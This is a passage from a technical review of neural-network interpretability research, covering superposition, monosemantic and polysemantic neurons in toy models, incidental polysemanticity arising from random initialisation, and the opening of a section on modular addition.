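### Faster training under superposition

Sharing can also affect training speed when a layer has fewer dimensions than features. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a student trained to reproduce the output of a teacher with 1,024 sparse features. Feature i occurs with frequency proportional to i^−a, and the teacher multiplies it by i^−b. Over much of training, the student's loss falls in proportion to t^−α, where t is training time and a larger α means a faster decline.

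A student with a separate dimension for every feature learns the common features first. By time t, it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) of them, and most of the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones. Adding up that loss gives

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

In the superposition experiments, the student first compressed the features into at most half as many dimensions, along fixed random directions. A bias and a ReLU at the output reduced the interference. The exponent was then close to 1 for all tested values of a and b. The student now reduced the error on all the features together, rather than learning them one after another as in stepwise learning.

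At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is about 0.09 without superposition and 1 with it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold acceleration, but the figure compares exponents rather than training times. Halving the loss requires doubling the total training time when the exponent is 1, but multiplying it by about 2,000 when the exponent is 0.09. The advantage disappears at b = 0.5, where the formula gives an exponent of 1 without superposition for every a.

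The advantage applies only to the middle of training. A student with fewer dimensions eventually reaches a plateau above zero, while the wider student can keep improving. The comparison also changes more than the number of dimensions, because the student without superposition had neither the bias nor the ReLU. Chen and colleagues say the exponent of 1 appears only when both are present, and they can't fully explain its value.

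When training could also adjust the random directions, the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, so the speed-up does not depend on keeping those directions fixed. But these students also had too few dimensions for their features. The experiments therefore show that training can be fast when superposition is unavoidable, but not that training would produce superposition in a layer with enough room. They also do not establish what individual neurons represent, because the compressed layer is linear and can rotate freely.

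### How speed can favour either outcome

Speed allows a single neuron to learn the whole component in the two-neuron model, but favours neurons shared between contexts in the context task. The formula k = √(4s² + λ²) helps to reconcile these results. The two-neuron model holds the correlation s fixed and varies the imbalance λ. *Make Haste Slowly* assumes that the weights start small and balanced, so λ is close to zero and differences in s determine which pathway is fastest. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both have lengths of at most 0.01, λ cannot exceed 0.0001, which changes a rate of 2 by only a few billionths.

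"Sharing" also means different things in the two models. In the first, two neurons share one component instead of one neuron learning it alone. In the second, one group of neurons serves several contexts. Both models have the same kind of competition, in which a fast pathway removes as much of the error as it can. This competition can reduce the number of neurons that represent a feature and increase the number of contexts in which each neuron is active. A network can therefore be specialised, in the sense of having no duplicate neurons, and still have neurons that are active in several contexts.

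The data determine whether a pathway learns faster by serving several parts of a task. In the context task, examples reinforce one another in the common pathway. In the XOR task with a small Δ, the two examples of a class mostly cancel, so separate pathways learn faster.

The two sources of speed also affect path-dependence differently. An advantage from imbalance can change with the seed, while one from correlation comes from the data, like the fixed learning order in the last section. In the context task with one hidden layer, Jarvis and colleagues saw no variation in the loss curves between runs, though the same pathways could occupy different neurons. Collisions at initialisation, where the starting weights determine which features share a neuron, are covered in the section on toy networks in which neurons mix features by chance.

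### Where the assumptions fail

All the exact solutions for the race assume *early alignment*, meaning that the weights turn towards the task's main directions before they grow much. This is plausible when the incoming weights start small, but k does not show whether it holds. The formula for k squares λ, so neurons with λ = −3 and λ = 3 have the same k. Yet large incoming weights can stay close to their random starting direction and make training lazy. Jarvis and colleagues cite earlier work on this effect and restrict their analysis to neurons with larger outgoing weights.

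Alignment also became unreliable in the context task with two hidden layers. Across 100 runs, the pathways aligned at different times and the loss curves varied. In a typical run, the common pathway aligned after about 500 passes through the data and the context pathways only after about 12,000. Some runs did not learn the exact optimal features. The gated network varied similarly and still reproduced the main stages, so it was useful even though it did not predict each run exactly.

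The second assumption is that the data are *mutually diagonalisable*, meaning that the directions in which the inputs vary independently are also the directions that the task uses. Whitened inputs satisfy this automatically, but correlated inputs often do not. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the target equals the first input. The independent directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the correlations with the target are (1, 0.5). A linear neuron that starts near zero therefore grows first towards (1, 0.5) and later turns towards (1, 0), so if training stops early, it still relies on both inputs. A single equation for the neuron's size cannot describe this turn. Jarvis and colleagues give a more general equation with an extra matrix that relates the two sets of directions, but it has no closed-form solution.

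The fixed gates are a further limitation. In the XOR and context tasks, gated networks whose gates were fixed from the start matched the ReLU networks. In general, though, the examples that activate a ReLU neuron, and therefore the ones it learns from, can change as its weights change. Jarvis and colleagues recovered the four pathways of the context task by recording activity throughout several runs and clustering neurons that were active on the same inputs. This method needs a trained network and assumes that each group keeps a consistent gating pattern during training, so it cannot yet predict the pathways of a network whose gates change.

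## Toy networks that reach the same loss with clean or mixed neurons

When the solved models cannot predict how neurons divide up a task, experiments on toy networks can still measure the result. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks on synthetic features and counted the neurons that each responded to only one feature. Networks with the same architecture, data and final loss had very different numbers of these neurons.

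### The task and the score

Each example starts as a list of 512 features. A feature is zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about eight are active in each example. A fixed random matrix maps the list to 64 numbers, which are the network's input. The network has 1,024 ReLU neurons and is trained to output the original 512 values, with squared error as the loss. There are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but the features still interfere because the input has only 64 dimensions.

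Jermyn and colleagues score neuron i by

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j))),

where F_j is an input with only feature j active, at strength 1, and h_i is the neuron's activation. The constant δ, 10^−10, only prevents division by zero. They call a neuron monosemantic if r_i is above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. A neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another scores 0.990 and fails. The score tests features one at a time, so it misses a neuron that also fires when two other features appear together.

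The neuron's *bias*, the constant added to its weighted sum, has a large effect on this score. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/8, positive or negative. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights match one feature exactly, so that feature gives an activation of 1. With a bias of zero, about half of the other 511 features also activate the neuron, by 0.1 on average. Together they add about 25 to the denominator, so the score is about 0.04. With a bias of −0.5, the neuron's own feature still gives 0.5, but the ReLU outputs zero for nearly all the others, so the score is usually 1.

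### Same loss, different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues first trained networks whose biases started near zero and that differed only in learning rate. Higher rates led to the same or very slightly lower loss, but many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks solved the task.

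The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, which is consistent with the overlap calculation. The pattern was similar when some features were much more common than others. Overfitting cannot explain the difference, because every batch contained new random examples. The capacity account cannot explain it either, because all the networks had the same number of neurons and equally sparse features.

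The comparison shows that the training procedure affects how many neurons are clean, but it does not measure how much two runs at the same learning rate differ. The networks were trained in batches of 8,192 examples with LAMB, a relative of Adam that rescales each layer's update, rather than with plain SGD. The result fits the earlier finding that large learning rates give image classifiers sparser features, but Jermyn and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

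### Starting with negative biases

If clean solutions have negative biases, starting with negative biases might lead training to them. Jermyn and colleagues tested this in three steps.

1. They shifted all the starting biases by −1. A neuron's weighted sum is typically only about 0.125 at the start, so this silenced every neuron and made the gradient zero.
2. They applied *weight decay*, a steady shrinkage towards zero, to the biases alone. The biases slowly rose until some inputs activated some neurons, and the gradient then took over.
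3. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so that the network would settle at a minimum of the ordinary loss.

Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was comparable to before. The starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature. Across several frequencies, starting biases below this threshold made 30 to 50 per cent of the neurons monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly when the starting biases were closer to zero.

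One plausible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a neuron with a strongly negative bias at first responds only to the inputs that give it the largest weighted sums. If those inputs mostly share one feature, early gradient updates strengthen the neuron's response to that feature more than to any other.

This method relies on path-dependence. At the end of training, no term in the loss favors negative biases or inactive neurons, and the loss has the same minima as without the method. The starting biases and the temporary decay only change which minimum training reaches.

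An *L1 penalty* on activity, by contrast, changes the loss itself by adding the sum of the neurons' activations, multiplied by a chosen strength. This moves the minima towards solutions with less activity. Jermyn and colleagues found that the best network with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic as the one with negative starting biases, with similar or slightly higher reconstruction error. Too strong a penalty harmed reconstruction, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons. The bias method also needs tuning, because fast decay leads to more mixed solutions and slow decay lengthens training. The two methods can also work together.

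### The mixed neurons that remain

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of very polysemantic neurons, which had positive biases. With 64 input dimensions, every network initialized with negative biases ended up with exactly 65 of these neurons, whatever the learning rate. There were 33 with 32 dimensions and 130 with 128.

Together, these neurons compute an almost linear function, because their positive biases keep them mostly in the range where the ReLU has no effect. Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the matrices that lead from the 512 features through these neurons to the 512 outputs. The singular values of the product were all close to 0 or 1, and at most 64 can differ from 0 because the input has only 64 dimensions. For most features, this path returned between 0.09 and 0.16 of the feature's strength. A projection onto 64 of 512 dimensions returns 64/512 on average, or 0.125, the middle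 of that range.

This small contribution lowers the loss because the clean neurons don't respond to weak signals. In one network, a feature with a single clean neuron had to reach a strength of about 0.4 before the neuron responded, since a weaker signal was probably interference. But a weak signal could also come from a real feature, so the best estimate for a weak signal is slightly above zero. The polysemantic neurons add that small amount for all the features at once. Where a feature had two clean neurons, the second was not redundant, because it made the estimate more accurate for strong signals.

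Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why these neurons always outnumbered the input dimensions by at least one. A possible reason is that the output layer has no biases, so the constant contributions from the neurons' positive biases have to cancel out. If 64 neurons carry 64 independent directions to the output, these contributions cannot cancel for any set of positive biases, but adding a 65th neuron makes it possible.

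### Where clean neurons have a cost

The effect of clean neurons on the loss depended on network width. With 16 to 128 neurons, negative starting biases made no visible difference to the loss. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons they made it slightly worse, and with more than 512 they made it slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that mixing compensates for having too few neurons for the task. Layers in language models probably have fewer neurons than features to represent, so clean neurons may increase the loss there.

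Clean neurons also gradually disappeared as the features became denser. Their number peaked when about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none were left by the time about 128 were active. This happened because the 64 input dimensions no longer contained enough information to recover so many features exactly. When features were very rare, the biases decayed before the network had learned them, and slower decay helped.

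In a harder task, the network received a compressed version of the difference between two feature lists and had to output the absolute value of each difference. On this task, unlike the first, solutions with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss, yet several networks that started with biases near −1 still ended up largely polysemantic. Reaching a clean solution also required a high learning rate or slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think the biases had risen past the useful range before the network learned the task. In one respect this is stronger evidence of path-dependence than the equal losses in the first task, because training missed a better solution that the same network could represent.

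### Are these separate basins?

A *basin* is a region of weight space from which training leads to the same minimum or connected set of minima. Jermyn and colleagues only weakly believe that the clean and mixed solutions are in separate basins. If a path of equal loss connected the two solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off. When all features were equally common, that number mostly stopped changing. When some features were much rarer, it kept rising, which they attribute to the network still learning the rarest ones.

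This evidence is indirect. Drift along a connected set of solutions can be very slow, as the theory of label noise showed, and large batches leave little noise to drive it. Measuring the loss along paths between trained networks would test the claim more directly.

### Which arrangements training visits

The decoder networks have too many solutions to list, but *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a case small enough to classify many of its solutions. It uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and two hidden dimensions, and exactly one feature is active at a time. The paper derives an exact formula for the loss and proves that several regular polygons are *critical points*, where the gradient is zero.

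- **Square.** The network reconstructs four features perfectly and drops the other two, for a loss of 0.111.
- **Pentagon.** It drops only one feature, but the other five interfere slightly, and the loss is 0.069.
- **Hexagon.** It represents all six features, with more interference, for a loss of 0.048.

These shapes have variants. The output for a dropped feature can be zero or a constant 1/12. The constant is the feature's average value and gives a slightly lower loss. In some squares, one or more of the four outputs have a bias so negative that they never activate. Counting the variants, Chen and colleagues describe 18 families of critical points.

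The loss plateaued while SGD was near one of these points, then dropped suddenly as it moved to the next. The longest sequence Chen and colleagues report went from a square with one inactive output to a square with all four outputs working, then to a pentagon, and finally to a pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature. Other runs stopped at a square. They started one set of runs close to a square to make such transitions easier to observe, and fewer than a third of 30 seeds showed one. The experiments therefore show possible routes, but not how often an ordinary random start would lead to each shape.

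A Bayesian account ignores the route. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it according to how well the weights fit n examples. The most probable region is then roughly the one with the lowest *free energy*,

F = nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the loss, c is a constant that depends on the prior, and λ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. A low λ means that the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss. The pentagon has λ = 7 and the hexagon has λ = 8.5. The difference is 1.5 because representing the sixth feature fixes two more weights and a bias, and each fixed parameter adds a half.

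According to the formula, the simpler pentagon has the lower free energy below about 600 examples, and the hexagon does above that. Chen and colleagues saw this switch between 600 and 700 examples when they sampled from the Bayesian distribution. Their SGD runs used 1,000 examples, at which the formula makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon, but they never observed SGD moving from one to the other. This may be because the two shapes are far apart or separated by a region of high loss, or the move may just be rare.

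Chen and colleagues therefore propose a connection in only one direction, which they call the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Whenever training moves from one arrangement to another, they hypothesize, the Bayesian preference also switches between the same two at some number of examples. Their calculations suggest this holds for most of the transitions they observed, but were inconclusive for two.

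The free-energy formula could also be applied to the decoder networks. If a clean and a mixed solution have the same loss, the first term is equal for both, and with enough examples the one with the smaller λ is more probable under the Bayesian account. Jermyn and colleagues did not estimate λ, so their results do not show which solution has the smaller value. The polygons cannot be used to answer this question because their hidden layer has no privileged basis.

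Larger versions of this toy model also use nearly all their available capacity. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran 3,200 experiments with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and the features' capacities always added up to almost the number of dimensions. They proved that if the total equals that number exactly, the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces and spread out evenly within each one. The polygons are examples of such groups.

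### Cleaner neurons in language models

Later attempts to train cleaner neurons in language models have mostly restricted the network instead of changing where training starts. One early method was SoLU, an activation function from Elhage and colleagues that weakens all but the strongest activations in a layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that weakening activations can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Their model keeps only the eight largest activations in each feedforward block and sets the rest to zero.

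The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons and was trained on simple children's stories. To score a neuron, Korznikov and colleagues had another language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to decide which of 20 new examples would activate it. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 86.6 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the cleaner neurons required layers eight times as wide.

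An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 66.7 per cent, so width alone made little difference. This is consistent with the decoder networks, in which spare neurons did not guarantee clean ones. But nobody knows how many features the stories contain, so this model may have had no spare neurons. All the models used the same seed, so the experiment can't show how much results vary between runs.

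In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the others to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Training therefore determined which weights were kept, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had tried a fixed random pattern of zero weights, which made the loss significantly worse.

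Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict Python code. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest part of the network that could do the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. In one task, closing a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. When they checked such units on the full training data, some but not all were exactly monosemantic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights also have individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

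Sparser weights made the models less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues call these models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones, but they have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense models to help explain the dense ones.

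Some uses may not need special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions of a computation as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. However, a neuron that matters for one task can still respond to unrelated features in other texts, so the neurons in a small set are not necessarily monosemantic.

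Researchers also disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity correlated positively with model capacity. The decoder networks showed both effects, depending on their width.

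## Toy networks in which neurons mix features by chance

The decoder networks in the last section had two neurons for every feature, yet many of them developed mixed neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that this can happen by chance. A neuron's random initial weights may make it the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both matches, and the neuron ends up representing both features even though other neurons are free. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*, to distinguish it from the mixing that is necessary when a network has too few neurons. Their network is simple enough that they can predict how many neurons will be mixed.

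### The model

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. It has n features and m neurons, with m at least n. Feature i has one weight for each neuron, and the list of these weights, W_i, is its *encoding*. If the input contains only feature i, the neurons' activations are the entries of W_i. The network uses the same weights to reconstruct the features, so its output for feature j is ReLU(W_i · W_j). It has no biases, and its random starting weights have a typical size proportional to 1/√m, so all encodings start with about the same length.

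Each training example contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss is

L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁],

where ‖W_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in W_i. The last term is an L1 penalty on the activations, with strength λ.

Clean and mixed networks can both reach the lowest possible loss. In a clean network, each feature has a weight close to 1 on its own neuron. In a mixed one, some pairs of features share a neuron, with weights close to 1 and −1. The product of their encodings is negative, so the output ReLU turns it into zero and neither feature disturbs the other. The penalty is the same in both networks. Three features cannot share a neuron this way because two of their weights would have the same sign.

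### Three forces on each weight

Leaving out a constant factor, gradient flow changes each encoding by

dW_i/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)W_j − λ sign(W_i).

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

- **Feature benefit** lengthens the encoding towards 1 and increases every weight in proportion to its size.
- **Interference** pushes apart encodings that point in similar directions.
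- **Regularisation** moves every non-zero weight towards zero at the same speed, λ, whatever its size.

Interference is weak at first when there are plenty of neurons, because random encodings in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Without it, the size of a non-zero weight follows

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)(|W_ik| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²).

Weights above the threshold θ grow and weights below it shrink. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons. The squared length is 0.83, so θ is about 0.59. Only the largest weight is above θ, so it grows and settles at about 0.95 after the other two have reached zero.

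The threshold θ rises as weights drop out. After an early phase, the length of the encoding changes slowly, so growth and shrinkage nearly balance and θ is close to ‖W_i‖²/‖W_i‖₁. This is an average of the remaining weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. The smallest remaining weight is always below this average and the largest above it, so weights keep dropping out until only one is left. The gaps between weights also widen throughout, so the neuron with the largest starting weight normally ends up with the whole feature.

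This takes roughly 1/λ time. Before then, the number of non-zero weights falls as 1/(λt)². Lecomte and colleagues simulated the process with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001. With the unknown constants set to 1, the formula gives about 100 non-zero weights at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000.

### Counting the collisions

Two features *collide* if the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both. For each feature, that neuron is equally likely to be any of the m neurons, independently of the other features, so two given features collide with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m).

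The two weights are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, both weights keep growing, and the neuron ends up mixed. Lecomte and colleagues call this a *benign* collision because it does not raise the loss. If the signs are the same, the collision is *malign*, and interference shrinks both weights, the smaller one faster. At least one of them soon reaches zero, and another neuron has to represent that feature. Only benign collisions produce mixed neurons, so their expected number is about n²/(4m).

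With 1,024 neurons, 256 features form 32,640 pairs, which gives about 32 collisions and 16 mixed neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 mixed neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest. The results followed this trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

The estimate works even when m is close to n, where collisions are common and a feature that loses its first neuron can collide again on the next. A different way of counting gives the same answer. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. If the n features end up in random places among the 2m, with at most one feature in each, the expected number of neurons with both places full is n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), which is again about n²/(4m).

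### Why extra neurons help so slowly

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, while doubling the number of neurons only halves the chance that a given pair collides. For the same reason, a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. With 256 features, the layer needs more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, before the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one. Even with 256² = 65,536 neurons, the chance that at least one is mixed is about 22 per cent. A layer with 10,000 features would need on the order of 100 million neurons. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that widening the layer is not a realistic way to eliminate this kind of mixing.

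Making mixing uncommon requires far fewer neurons than eliminating it. The fraction of features that have to share a neuron is about n/(2m), or one in eight with 1,024 neurons and one in 32 with 4,096.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a similar threshold for sparse autoencoders. It shows that with at least n² neurons, each of n features very probably has a neuron that focuses on it alone at initialisation, and that this helps training recover the feature. The remaining neurons may still mix features.

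### Why the model needs the L1 penalty

The hidden layer of this autoencoder is linear. Without the penalty, the loss depends only on the lengths of the encodings and the angles between them, so rotating the encodings doesn't change the loss, and individual neurons have no special meaning.

A commenter on the post asked why the penalty was necessary, since benign collisions would not increase the loss without it either, and expected even more mixing in that case. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would have non-zero weights for every feature, but replied that it would then make more sense to ask about the angles between encodings than about single neurons. The penalty creates a privileged basis because it depends on how many neurons share a feature. An encoding of length 1 incurs a penalty of λ if it uses one neuron and 32λ if it is spread evenly over 1,024.

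The penalty therefore makes it meaningful to ask whether a neuron is mixed, but it also causes the collisions by concentrating each feature in one neuron. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties are uncommon and are not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. Another commenter, Katta, suggested that a more principled demonstration would have a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features. The decoder networks of the last section had both, but their features already overlapped in the 64-dimensional input, so they do not isolate the effect of chance.

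A ReLU on the hidden layer would also rule out this kind of benign collision, because a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation for one of its features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could still share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context, because the network could then use the context to tell which one is present.

### Noise as a second cause

Incidental polysemanticity can have causes other than an explicit penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), a later workshop paper, reports that noise in the neurons' activations can also lead to it.

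Noise can favour storing a feature in a single neuron. Suppose each neuron's activation is randomly raised or lowered by 0.1, and the output for an absent feature would be −0.1 before the ReLU. If the feature has a weight of 1 on one neuron, the noise can raise this value to 0 at most, so the output stays correct. If the feature instead has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, the total noise has the same variance, but it exceeds 0.1 about 14 per cent of the time and makes the output wrong. This effect depends on the shape of the noise. Independent bell-curve noise of equal variance on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so in this model it cannot favour individual neurons.

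In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire rarely and specialise in high-variance features of the data. Training can therefore concentrate features in a few neurons without any explicit penalty, though this does not establish how often collisions follow in ordinary networks.

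### What happens when features occur together

In this model, no example contains more than one feature. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* thought the result probably depended heavily on this. The commenter predicted that if features appeared independently and not too rarely, mixing would decrease a great deal, perhaps to zero with enough training.

When two features that share a neuron are both present, they cancel out, as in the two-feature example in the background section. The expected error is again 2p², which is 0.18 for features present 30 per cent of the time but only 0.0002 for features present 1 per cent of the time.

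Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the competition between neurons to determine the outcome most of the time and agreed that it would be worth measuring. The commenter found this plausible but still wanted an experiment that varied how often features occur together.

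Longer training might not undo a collision, even when the features occur together. Suppose training moves a small part of one feature's encoding, of size ε, to an unused neuron. On examples with both features, this lowers the squared error by at most about 2ε², but it raises the penalty by about λε whenever the feature is present. For small enough ε, the increase in the penalty exceeds the reduction in error, so small changes to the weights do not separate the features. The features would end up separate only if joint examples prevented the collision earlier, while each feature was still spread over several neurons, or if random fluctuations carried the weights past this barrier.

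*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves that, in its model, the best representation assigns separate neurons to separate sources if every combination of the sources' extreme values occurs in the data. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the two features never occur together, so one of these combinations is missing. The theorem therefore gives the commenter's prediction some support, but it describes the best representation, which training may not reach.

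In the decoder networks, by contrast, neurons mixed features more when the features were more frequent. This is not a clean test, because the input then had too few dimensions for the features.

Sparse autoencoders can also mix features because they occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this mixing depends on how often two features are present at the same time, rather than on whether they are correlated. Representing a frequent pair with one entry takes less activity than using two. An L1 penalty might have the same effect in the toy model. Occasional examples containing both features could then discourage mixing, while features that nearly always occur together might share a neuron because that reduces the penalty.

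### Changing the start or splitting the neurons

Since these collisions come from the starting weights, a different initialisation might prevent them. Making the random encodings exactly perpendicular probably wouldn't help much, because two random perpendicular vectors with 1,024 entries still have their largest entries in the same position about once in 1,024 cases. Giving each feature a larger starting weight on its own neuron would prevent collisions, but in a real network nobody knows the features in advance. The negative starting biases that Jermyn and colleagues used don't require knowing the features, but it is unclear whether they work by preventing collisions.

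Lecomte and colleagues proposed a repair for after training:

1. Duplicate the mixed neuron.
2. Halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal.
3. Add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights.
4. Train for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

In their model, this would probably work only about half the time. The L1 penalty would again concentrate each feature in one copy, and the noise would determine which. If the noise is independent for the two features, they end up in the same copy half the time, and their opposite signs let them share it again. Repeating the procedure on the neurons that remain mixed would clear 16 mixed neurons with about 32 extra neurons on average, whereas widening the layer to n² would take more than 64,000.

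Later methods split mixed units in trained image networks without further training. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a channel (a unit that applies the same filter across the image) with three new ones. Two each respond to one concept, and the third carries what is needed to recover the original activation. *DUNE* (2026) identifies which units in the previous layer contribute when a unit is strongly active, groups these patterns of contribution, and creates one subunit for each group. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original, so the network's output does not change.

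These methods show that a mixed unit can have separable inputs, but not why it was mixed. Both add units to the network, which can separate features whether they shared a neuron by chance or for lack of room. PURE, which separates a neuron's different circuits, doesn't identify the cause either. Ivanov and colleagues summarize it as showing that much polysemanticity reflects overlapping circuits, which could arise from either cause.

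### Telling chance from necessity

Lecomte and colleagues asked whether incidental mixing can be distinguished from necessary mixing using only a network's final state, and which kind is more common in real networks. Based on the toy models, the two kinds may differ in several ways that researchers could look for.

In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, doubling the number of neurons halves the number that mix features, but some still do even when the network has far more neurons than features. If mixing came only from a shortage of neurons, it should stop once there are enough for each feature to have its own.

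When neurons are scarce, the most important features tend to keep their own. In one toy model of Elhage and colleagues, every feature had its own neuron when features were present at least half the time. When they were present 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, but the next three shared two. Sharing would not follow an order of importance if the features differed only in their starting weights and came to share neurons by chance.

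Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing a network's reconstruction with the best reconstruction possible with perpendicular feature directions at the same width. The benefit should be positive when mixing is necessary, but chance mixing in the autoencoder has no benefit because perpendicular directions can already reconstruct every feature.

These tests are hard to apply to a real network because they require knowing its features, or at least how many it has. For example, when Korznikov and colleagues made an ordinary language model eight times wider, its neurons became only slightly easier to interpret. The extra neurons should greatly reduce chance collisions if the number of features stays the same, but a wider model may also learn more features.

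Differences between seeds are not enough to identify the cause of mixing either. The starting weights determine which features collide by chance, but also which features become neighbours when five have to share two dimensions. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) suggests that one has to disentangle superposition to see how similar two networks' representations are. Networks could therefore contain similar features in different arrangements, and either kind of mixing could produce those differences.

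Similarities between networks are more informative, because chance collisions alone should not recur in independently trained models. Gong (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found counterintuitive interference patterns shared by two small language models and used them to design interventions that also predictably changed the behaviour of larger Llama and Gemma models. This is evidence that mixing is not purely random, but chance may still contribute, since a search for shared patterns would miss collisions unique to one model.

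In language models, ambiguous words can also make a neuron look as if it mixes features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear to respond to several concepts because the inputs that activate it contain the same word in different senses, such as a river bank and a savings bank. Such a neuron may be responding to the word itself, which would explain its behaviour without chance or a shortage of neurons.

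## Modular addition: why each neuron settles on one frequency

Modular addition is one of the few tasks whose best solution theorists know in detail, including what each neuron should represent. Trained networks come close to that solution but differ from run to run in other respects.

### The task and how waves solve it

In modular addition, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p, where a and b are integers from 0 to p − 1. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Most studies use a prime p, such as 59 or 71, and many encode each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere.

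With this encoding, a hidden neuron has a weight u(a) for each possible first number, a weight v(b) for each possible second number, and an outgoing weight w(c) for each possible answer. Each list of weights is a constant plus a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the p values. The number of cycles is the wave's *frequency*. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and a neuron's weights can combine all of them or use just one.

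In principle, one frequency k is enough to solve the task. Suppose the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, but with p = 59 the best wrong answer still scores 0.994. Adding up the scores for all 29 frequencies gives 29 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, because the cosines all peak only at the right answer.

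Neurons that square their inputs can compute these scores exactly. One neuron squares the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Another squares their difference and has the opposite outgoing weights. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, the pair multiplies the two waves. The score for one frequency is a sum of four such products, each multiplied by a wave in c that the outgoing weights supply, so eight neurons per frequency are enough.

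### The margin theorem

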